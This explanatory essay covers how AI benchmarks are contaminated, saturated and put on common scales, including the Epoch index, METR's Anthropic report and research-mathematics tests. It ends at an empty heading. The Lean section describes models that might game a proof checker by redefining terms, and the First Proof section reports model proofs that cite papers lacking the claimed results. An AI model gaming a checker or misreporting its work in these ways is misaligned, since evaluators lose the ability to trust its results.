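The most direct way to check whether test questions appeared in training is to search the training data for them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking first for identical stretches of text, then for near-duplicates, and finally for tasks with the same meaning in different words. The later steps matter because paraphrasing a test item is enough to hide it from a search for matching text, as *BAITBENCH*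 (2026) points out in its review of earlier work. Only someone with access to the training data can run such a search, and frontier developers rarely publish theirs.

Outsiders can instead test a model's memory by giving it the beginning of a test item, or just the item's name, and checking whether it supplies details it couldn't have worked out. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers got GPT-4 to reproduce material from AG News, a news-sorting benchmark. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, reports that in OpenAI's audit of the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task from its ID number alone. Successful recall is strong evidence that the model saw the item, but a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so failed recall is only weak evidence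 that it didn't.

Researchers can check whether a model saw a test's questions in training by writing new questions in the same style and comparing its scores. They don't need access to the training data, and they don't need to get the model to recite the old questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, by writing a new set called GSM1k. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* reports that some models, including Google's Gemma 7B and Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, scored as much as 10 percent higher on the old set. On two sets of 1,000 questions, a fall from 85% to 75% would be more than five standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, which suggests that the new questions weren't harder, since harder questions should lower every model's score.

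Testers can also alter the old questions. Suppose a problem asks what 12 loaves cost at £3 each, and the tester changes 12 to 14. A model that still answers £36 is probably remembering the original. GSM-Symbolic, discussed earlier, uses templates to make many such variants of each problem. A drop in score on altered questions is harder to interpret than a wrong answer like £36, because new numbers can make the arithmetic more difficult.

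Fresh and altered questions are much worse at detecting training on similar material than training on the test questions themselves. A model trained on thousands of school maths problems will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so its two scores will match. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of such training by giving every model the same amount.

The researchers compared 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models, or trained them a little further, on the same practice questions: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards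 the newer models' lead was half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant.

A second experiment suggests that copied items weren't the main reason for the lead. The usual versions of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, don't show the model a list of options. Instead, a program checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. The newer models had no significant lead on these versions, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorising the questions should have helped the newer models in both formats, so they had probably just become better at multiple choice.

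In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) applied a similar idea to Alibaba's small mathematics models. Other research groups had fine-tuned these models for reasoning and reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model's. Wang and Heckel briefly trained every model on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. This training almost eliminated the fine-tuned models' average lead.

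To check whether the gains came only from having seen the test questions, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of a 500-question test. The models did almost equally well on the half they hadn't seen. A more serious objection is that the practice may have taught the base model some reasoning. If so, the fine-tuned models really were better beforehand, and the base model caught up. Even so, the result shows that a little practice can reproduce much of the reported improvement. One exception was a family of models that had learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and kept a consistent lead.

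### Can rankings survive when scores don't?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who worked on the study of 56 models, thinks researchers should care less about scores and more about rankings. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) concedes much of the case against benchmarks, including that researchers may tune models to the quirks of a test and that scores can give a skewed picture of ability. In an article of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years. He argues that the method worked anyway because models keep their order from one dataset to another, even though their scores change. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking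 To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview with Hardt, he now thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

Hardt's best evidence comes from image recognition. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset his group made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size and number of categories. People had carefully curated ImageNet, while ImageNot came from a noisy web search that matched pictures to nearby captions. When the group trained well-known types of image model on ImageNot from scratch, they ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

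Hardt is also not very worried about wrong labels. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that the best way to find the better of two classifiers on a fixed budget is to collect one label for each of many items instead of several labels for each of fewer items. Suppose the budget for comparing the 97% and 99% models allows 594 labels, and each label is wrong 5% of the time. With one label on each of 594 questions, the models are 1.29 standard errors apart. With three labels on each of 198 questions and a majority vote, only about 0.7% of the final labels are wrong, but the gap shrinks to 1.22 standard errors.

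That advice depends on new questions being easy to get and labels being the main expense. For tests like FrontierMath, experts have to write every question, so it makes sense to check each one carefully. The ImageNet reversal also shows the risk that one model may match wrong labels more often than another.

Hardt says that unequal preparation threatens the rankings of language models, and he proposes giving every model equal practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.52 without extra practice, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. It rose to 0.76,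 or about 88% of model pairs, after each model had practised for each test. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This is good evidence that a ranking of a wide range of models can be trusted, but much weaker evidence about the top of a saturated leaderboard. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and most tests can distinguish a very small model from one 200 times its size. On a saturated test, the leading models are close together. Suppose the 97% and 99% models took two separate tests of 198 questions each. With perfect keys, the two tests would put them in the same order about 86% of the time. With 5% of the keys wrong, that would fall to 65%, compared with 50% by chance. If the tester compared the models question by question, the two tests would agree about 85% of the time even with the wrong keys.

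Equal practice is unlikely to help much here. Outsiders often lack permission to train frontier models, and practice would push already high scores even closer to the maximum. It also changes what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues say their method shows a model's potential after practice, and that ordinary testing is still useful for judging a model without the extra practice.

Some decisions require more than a reliable ranking. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, distinguishes between using a benchmark to guide progress and using it to certify that a system is ready for use. Hardt's argument supports the first use. Certification depends on the error rate itself, and a test whose answer key is wrong on 5% of questions can't show that a model's error rate is below 1%.

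## Putting many tests on one scale

A ranking shows which of two models is better but not by how much, and a benchmark that separates models for only a year or two can't track long-term progress. MMLU covers the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and FrontierMath Tier 4 covers 2025 and 2026, but subtracting a score on one from a score on the other is meaningless. Item response theory, a statistical method long used in school and university testing, can help with both problems because it estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, on one scale.

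### Ability and difficulty

Let θ be a model's ability and b an item's difficulty. In the usual version of the theory,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The item's slope, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. With a slope of 1, a model has a 73% chance at one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. With a slope of 2, it has an 88% chance at one unit above.

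The formula is simpler in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = e^(a(θ − b))

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.7 when the slope is 1.

An item tells us most about a model that passes it about half the time. Take two models whose abilities differ by a small amount d, and let P be their approximate chance of success. Their chances differ by about a × P(1 − P) × d, because a × P(1 − P) is the steepness of the curve at that point. Luck in a single mark has variance P(1 − P), as in the standard error formula. Squaring the difference, dividing by the variance and leaving out d gives the item's information:

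information = (a × P(1 − P))² ÷ (P(1 − P)) = a² × P(1 − P)

With a slope of 1, an item gives 0.25 units of information about a model that passes it half the time, and 0.038 about a model that passes it 96% of the time. It takes six or seven items with a 96% pass rate to give as much information as one with a 50% pass rate.

The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. On a test of 198 equally difficult items, it is 0.14 units for a model that scores 50%, 0.36 for one that scores 96% and 0.71 for one that scores 99%. The ability estimate therefore becomes less precise near the ceiling, even though the standard error of the score shrinks.

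Guessing changes this a little. For questions with four options, analysts start the curve at 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the most informative question is then one that the model answers correctly about 68% of the time.

### How overlap joins two tests

Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both. We can treat each test as one large item with a slope of 1, so that a model's score represents its chance of success.

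| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 90% | 20% |
| C | not taken | 60% |

On the old test, A's odds are 1 and B's are 9. On the new test, B's odds are 0.25 and C's are 1.5, six times B's. C's odds should therefore be 9 × 6 = 54 times A's on either test, even though A and C never took the same test. C would score about 98% on the old test, and A about 3% on the new one.

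Taking natural logarithms turns these ratios into units of ability. B is 2.2 units above A, and C is 1.8 units above B, so C is 4.0 units above A. The new test is 3.6 units harder than the old one.

All of this depends on B. If the old test has 198 questions, chance variation in B's 90% score alone gives the link a standard error of 0.24 units. If B had scored 98%, the standard error would be 0.51 units. The best models for linking two tests score near the middle on both, but such models are hard to find when the new test is much harder.

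A single linking model also can't show whether the two tests have the same slope. If the new test's slope were 2, C's lead over B would be 0.9 units instead of 1.8. Comparing the slopes requires at least one more model that took both tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources, where the harness often differed from model to model. To ensure enough overlap between models, they included only those with scores on at least four benchmarks.

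Each benchmark plays the part of a single item:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds.

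The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5, in its "high" setting, 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and 0.55 units is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise is close to a straight line even though the fit uses no dates. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is roughly four months of progress at that rate.

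Epoch's published index uses larger numbers than the paper. It puts GPT-4 at 125.8, OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 at about 142 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. Judging by the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales, one unit in the paper equals about 23 published points, so the paper's trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points. Epoch's more recent estimate, with data to 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. If the paper's trend had continued from GPT-5, the frontier would have reached about 164 by September 2026, slightly below its actual level.

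The formula fits the data well but unevenly, explaining on average about 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. They also think the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. Most models score near zero on those tests, and the curve is almost flat there, so a score carries little information.

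### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

The index puts models in a plausible order, but ten points may not mean the same gain at 160 as at 130. The three models in the earlier example have abilities of 0, 2.2 and 4.0, so the second step is slightly smaller than the first and progress seems to be slowing. Their odds on the old test are 1, 9 and 54, so on that scale the second step is more than five times the first and progress seems to be speeding up sharply. Both scales give the same order and predict exactly the same scores, so we can't use test results to choose between them.

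The even spacing comes from the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. Treating these rises as equal is a convention, and another S-shaped curve with different tails might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The fit also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted and stretched.

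Changes in the mix of tests cause another problem. People write new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the tests change along with the models. Suppose models gain 0.8 units a year in mathematics and 0.4 in everything else. If mathematics grew from a quarter of the tests to three quarters, the yearly rise in a simple average would go from 0.5 to 0.7. The index would show a 40% speed-up even though the models were improving as fast as before.

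In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, arrived that year. Many new tests of mathematics and coding, which suit these models well, arrived the same year, so some of the acceleration could come from the tests.

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't capture everything a model can do. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative, and they defend it by its results. Its ranking of models matches what users report, and changing the minimum number of benchmarks per model makes little difference. The index also tracks the logarithm of models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete), with an R² of 0.85.

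That last result is weaker support than it looks, because the index matches the logarithm of the time horizon. A steady rise on the index corresponds to a time horizon that keeps doubling. Both measures rank the models the same way, but gains that stay constant on the index keep growing when measured by time horizon.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a better reply to the worry about changing tests by looking for the same acceleration in several measures. It prepares the data for each in four ways, for instance by using only models that set a record on release or only the main numbered releases. The 2024 speed-up also appeared in time horizons and in an index made only from mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. The speed-up is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset, though time horizons and the mathematics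 index also favour the kind of work that reasoning models do well.

So the index is fairly reliable for ranking models and for comparing rates of progress over a short period with a stable set of tests, but much less so for measuring how much smarter models have become over several years.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic after its staff had spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data. The Indian Express reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR saying more plainly that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two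 years before.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

The ratio of two rates doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or unit, but it can change if a point stands for more improvement at some levels of the scale than at others. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 in the year after. The speed-up would vanish if each point above the October 2025 level stood for only 53% as much improvement as a point below it, or 67% at the lower end of the confidence interval. Nobody can rule that out from the scores, and a confidence interval for the two rates doesn't allow for it. But the value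 of a point would have to fall quite sharply, and close to the October 2025 level.

Even if we accept the scale, a faster year may mean that the pace changed, or that there was a single jump with the old pace before and after it. This table continues the invented example, with the index at 150 in October 2025 and a possible jump of nine points in April 2026.

| Reading | Early April 2026 | Late April 2026 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
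|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pace of 19 points a year | 159.5 | 159.5 | 169 | 188 |
| Old pace of 10 points a year, plus a jump of 9 | 155 | 164 | 169 | 179 |

The two readings agree in October 2026 and never differ by more than 4.5 points before that, but a year later they are nine points apart. To tell them apart sooner, researchers need scores accurate to a few points for several models on each side of the supposed jump.

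Claude Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, was a plausible candidate for a jump because it scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about Mythos, suspected a one-off gain from training a much larger model, and pointed out that the next smaller model, Opus 4.7, was still on the old straight line. The commenter added that this argument would be weaker if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Mythos's outputs, because Mythos may then have been what kept the smaller model on the line.

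The results depend on which models are included. METR's data covers three recent internal models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no other change, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

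Including unreleased models makes the record more complete, but all models need to be dated the same way. Public models usually come out some time after they finish training. If an analyst dates old models by their release and new ones by the end of training, the new ones appear too early and the recent slope looks too steep. In the invented example, moving the last model three months later would lower the speed-up from 1.9 to about 1.5.

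The speed-up also depends on the starting rate, and METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal pace was 12 points a year instead of 10, a gain of 19 points is a 1.6-fold speed-up. METR also notes that the index's tasks are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other kinds of work. But METR's estimate could be too low if AI systems take over more of the research.

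Epoch's public index shows no such doubling. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the frontier rose by about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. This is consistent with METR's result, because Epoch follows the best public model from any company, while METR followed one company's models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or public models may lag behind the companies' internal ones. But the figure of 1.9 shouldn't be taken as the speed-up of the whole field.

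METR also estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people responded quickly and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

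Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as their agreement allowed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. The public version relies heavily on the index, so readers must judge the acceleration largely by a measure whose scale is disputed.

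The scores of Anthropic's models have probably been rising faster since late 2025, and its internal models' scores make it less likely that this was a single jump. The evidence that the rate doubled is weaker, and most of the evidence about the cause is unavailable.

### Ability from items that every model solves

Researchers can also use item response theory to test whether a saturated benchmark still holds useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looks for this information in transcripts, the full records of how a model reasoned, used tools and reached its answer. Two models that get an item right earn the same mark, but one may have worked more capably.

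The researchers tested the prediction methods on past models in half-year steps. At each step, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references and tried to predict the ability of eight newer ones. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The methods were given only correct transcripts from saturated items, up to 100 each in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers then used item response theory to measure each model's actual ability on the remaining, harder items.

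The best method was pairwise judging. A judge model reads the task and two correct transcripts, then picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. It sees every pair in both orders, because judge models can favour a position. If the new model wins w of its n comparisons with a reference model, then

log odds of winning = ln((w + 1) ÷ (n − w + 1))

Adding 1 to each side keeps the result finite when one model wins every time. The judge also compares the reference models with one another. Since the researchers know those models' abilities, they can work out how much the log odds rise for each unit of ability, a number k. This gives

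ability of new model = ability of reference model + log odds ÷ k

If the new model wins 74 of 98 comparisons, the log odds are ln(75 ÷ 25), or 1.1. With k at 0.8, the new model is about 1.4 units above the reference. The method repeats this for every reference model and benchmark, then takes an average that gives more weight to benchmarks on which the judge was reliable.

One example is a GPQA Diamond question about the energy levels of a simple quantum system. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b recognised a standard result and answered in 722 characters. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, derived the result from first principles in 2,141 characters, and the judge preferred its transcript whichever of the two came first. When the judge rated each transcript separately, it gave both 6 out of 10. It also missed an error in GLM-5.2's derivation, which gives the sum of two squares as 1 when it should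 be 2. So its preference depended more on whether there was a derivation than on whether the derivation was right.

Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline. However, the baseline is easy to beat because it gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which is too low whenever models are improving.

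The study's own ability estimates allow a rough comparison with a better baseline, the trend in average ability. In coding, the average model was at −0.91 in early 2025, 0.31 in late 2025 and 1.33 in early 2026. Assuming the same rise again would have given a prediction of 1.52 for every model in early 2026, with a mean squared error of about 0.14. Pairwise judging also had an error of 0.14 in coding, averaged over both half-years. The comparison isn't exact, because the ability averages come from all the items instead of only the hard ones. But much of the 5.3-fold improvement may come from knowing that newer models are better. The transcripts are still useful, because a trend gives every new model the same ability and can't reveal a change of pace.

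The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. Hiding the models' reasoning made the errors three to four times as large in every subject except mathematics. This is a problem because developers of closed models usually hide the reasoning. Even so, with the reasoning hidden for every model, the method beat the baseline on all six closed models in the coding test, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

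The judge performed worst on the first reasoning models, in early 2025. The researchers had calibrated it on models from late 2024, which didn't reason at length. In mathematics, it placed the five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five and 0.24 for the three conventional models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length and style of the reasoning can't fully explain it.

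That is a serious weakness in a method meant to replace scores, because people would especially want it to detect a new kind of model. Recalibrating the judge would require reference models of the new kind with known abilities. This study measured its reference models' abilities with items that some of the best models still failed, so even a method that uses only solved items depends on someone writing harder ones.

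## Harder questions and problems nobody has solved

The usual response to a saturated test is to write a harder one that is just as easy to mark. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are examples.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

To get difficult questions, Phan and colleagues offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. They also offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Writers tested each question on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and a short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

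This filter lowers the first scores more than the difficulty of the questions alone would. Suppose a model always gets 70% of the candidate questions wrong, always gets 10% right, and gets the other 20% right half the time. It scores 20% on the whole pool. The filter removes the 10% it always gets right and about half of the 20% it sometimes gets right. On the remaining questions, the same model scores about 6% at its next attempt.

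GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%, although all three had been used to filter the questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had not been used in the filtering, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. But Grok 2 wasn't used either and scored only 3.0%, so the questions were also hard for models that had no part in choosing them.

The filter also concentrates faulty questions, as discussed earlier, and this gets worse as models improve. Let f be the share of candidates with a wrong answer key, and q the share of sound questions that the models fail. If questions with wrong keys always pass, then

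faulty share after filtering = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × q)

In the earlier example, with f at 3% and q at 16%, the faulty share was about 16%. If better models fail only 5% of the sound questions, that share rises to 38%, and if they fail 1%, to 76%. So each generation of filtered tests needs more careful human checking than the last. For Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

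FrontierMath's problems take specialists hours or days to solve. According to Epoch AI, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. Each answer is an integer or a symbolic expression. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the problems suitable for training, because a program can check the answers automatically and reward a model for each correct one. The paper adds that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of the problems and solutions.

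Each question in these tests must have an answer that someone already knows. With Tier 4 nearly solved, the next step up in difficulty is problems that no human has solved.

### Problems a program can check

In some open problems, the goal is an object that is very hard to find but easy to check. One example is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half the columns. There are 2^446,224 possible grids, far too many to search, but a program can check any one of them by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

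The Hadamard problem was one of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set that Epoch AI had expanded to 50 by the end of July 2026. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and Epoch commissioned a program to check solutions to each one. In August, Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

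A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties but can't show that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the verifiers could accept. The maximum score is therefore an unknown number between 30 and 45 out of 50. If models solved 30 problems and then stopped improving, the test couldn't show whether they had reached its ceiling (saturation) or their own limit (stagnation).

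The verifiers can also be wrong. In July Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers wouldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. In September it removed another because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check exists.

It can also be unclear who solved a problem. In August a team using AI solved a long-standing problem about M23, a famous group of symmetries. One member said there was no clear boundary between the human and the AI reasoning. Epoch recorded the solution as human because its rule at the time required the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI. A month later it added a "human + AI" label and changed the status of several problems. The number of problems counted as "solved by AI" therefore depends partly on how Epoch assigns credit.

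### The Erdős problems

Most open problems ask for a proof rather than an object that can be checked, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The benchmark has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom picked them for interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on a website he runs. A model can solve a conjecture by proving or disproving it.

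One of the conjectures, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős thought the largest number in any such set had to be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

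A proof in Lean still needs careful grading. A model could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. The checking program therefore compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, rejects extra assumptions and rechecks the whole proof from scratch.

In the main run, published in September 2026, five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two and the other four solved none. By the test for paired comparisons described earlier, 2 against 0 alone is no evidence of a difference, because two coin tosses land the same way half the time. But Astra also solved the same two problems in all eight of its other attempts at them, each time for less than $300, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Its success rate on problems of this kind is much less certain, because solving 2 out of 68 gives a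 Wilson interval of about 1% to 10%.

The score depends heavily on the budget. Astra's two counted solutions cost $218 and $247. In the same run, it also disproved the 1931 conjecture for $405, which was possible because the software calculated Astra's costs at an older model's lower prices, raising the real limit to about $550. Adamczewski and Bloom left this solution out of the score. The same run would therefore give 0, 2 or 3 solutions at limits of $200, $300 and $550, though a model that is told its budget may also pace its spending differently.

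Across all attempts, including unsystematic ones with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 for more than $220,000. That is about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with $10,000 in the main run. Most of the extra money went on failures, including 172 completed attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved.

A set of open problems has no useful human score to compare models with, because the human score at launch is zero by definition, after an unknown amount of effort. On GLUE, readers could see how close models were to the non-experts' average. The closest substitute for open problems is Bloom's judgement that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and he calls the selection very personal and subjective.

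By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. That 25% counts solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help, so it isn't comparable with Astra's 3%.

The solutions will probably end up in the training data of later models. Epoch proposes dropping the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This brings back the filtering problem of Humanity's Last Exam. If Epoch dropped all 17, it would remove everything Astra had solved, so Astra would score zero on the other 51. A newer model that solved two of those would look like a large improvement, even if it was no better than Astra.

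### Tasks with no top score

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to ask for the best result a model can achieve instead of a correct answer. In *AlgoTune* (2025), Press, Amos and colleagues give models 154 working programs for problems in mathematics, physics and computer science, and ask for faster ones. For each task,

speedup r = running time of the original ÷ running time of the model's program

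A program that gives invalid results or is slower than the original counts as a speedup of 1. The overall score for N tasks is the harmonic mean:

score = N ÷ (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + ... + 1/r_N)

The score measures how much faster the whole collection would run if every original program took the same time. Suppose a model has speedups of 1, 1, 2 and 10 on four tasks. Its score is 4 ÷ 2.6, or 1.54. Making the fastest program another ten times faster raises the score only to 1.59, while doubling the speed of one program the model had failed to improve raises it to 1.90. As long as two of the four tasks stay at 1, the score can't reach 2, however fast the others become, so scores can level off even on a scale with no official maximum.

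The harmonic mean keeps one very high result from dominating the score, which is sensible for ranking models. But equal gains in the score don't represent equal progress. Going from 1 to 2 saves half of the original running time, and going from 2 to 3 saves another sixth. The score also doesn't measure how difficult a gain was to achieve. A routine change, such as moving a slow loop to a compiled language, may make a program 50 times faster, while a new algorithm may save only 10% of the running time. Press and colleagues found that models mostly made routine improvements and didn't discover new algorithms.

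Other benchmarks of this type use different scales. ALE-Bench takes optimisation problems, such as planning delivery routes, from a Japanese programming contest and rates a model by where it would have ranked among the human contestants. This ranking provides a human baseline, which open problems lack, but a program that ranks first can't rise further. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small model for a chosen test, and the score is the trained model's result on that test. The scale goes up to 100%, but nobody knows how high an agent can score in ten hours.

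On all three, a higher score is good evidence of a better result on the same task with the same resources, but the size of the gain is a poor measure of how much more capable the model is.

### When mathematicians have to check

Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language, and other specialists have to read them. In February 2026 Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine other mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had solved all ten, usually in five pages or less, but had never made the answers public. This guaranteed that the questions were solvable and that no model had seen the solutions.

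They let anyone try the questions for about a week, set no grading scheme, and said that ten questions were too few to make a benchmark. In their own tests, the best public models struggled with many of them when given one attempt. Harvard's Mathematics Department reports that some submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much of the work AI had done by itself.

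In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves on a second set of ten problems. They gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses up to 24 hours with no human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the 39 solutions, with at least two referees per solution, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

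Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Two more received an attempt that might work after major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven answers basically correct. The Wilson interval for a score of seven out of ten is about 40% to 89%.

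The referees' reports are more informative than the score. One system solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the referees. On a geometry problem, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem, and several solutions reused his wording without citing him. Many solutions gave the routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Such proofs are slow to mark because they lack detail where the reader most needs it. According to Harvard FAS, Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings.

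### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

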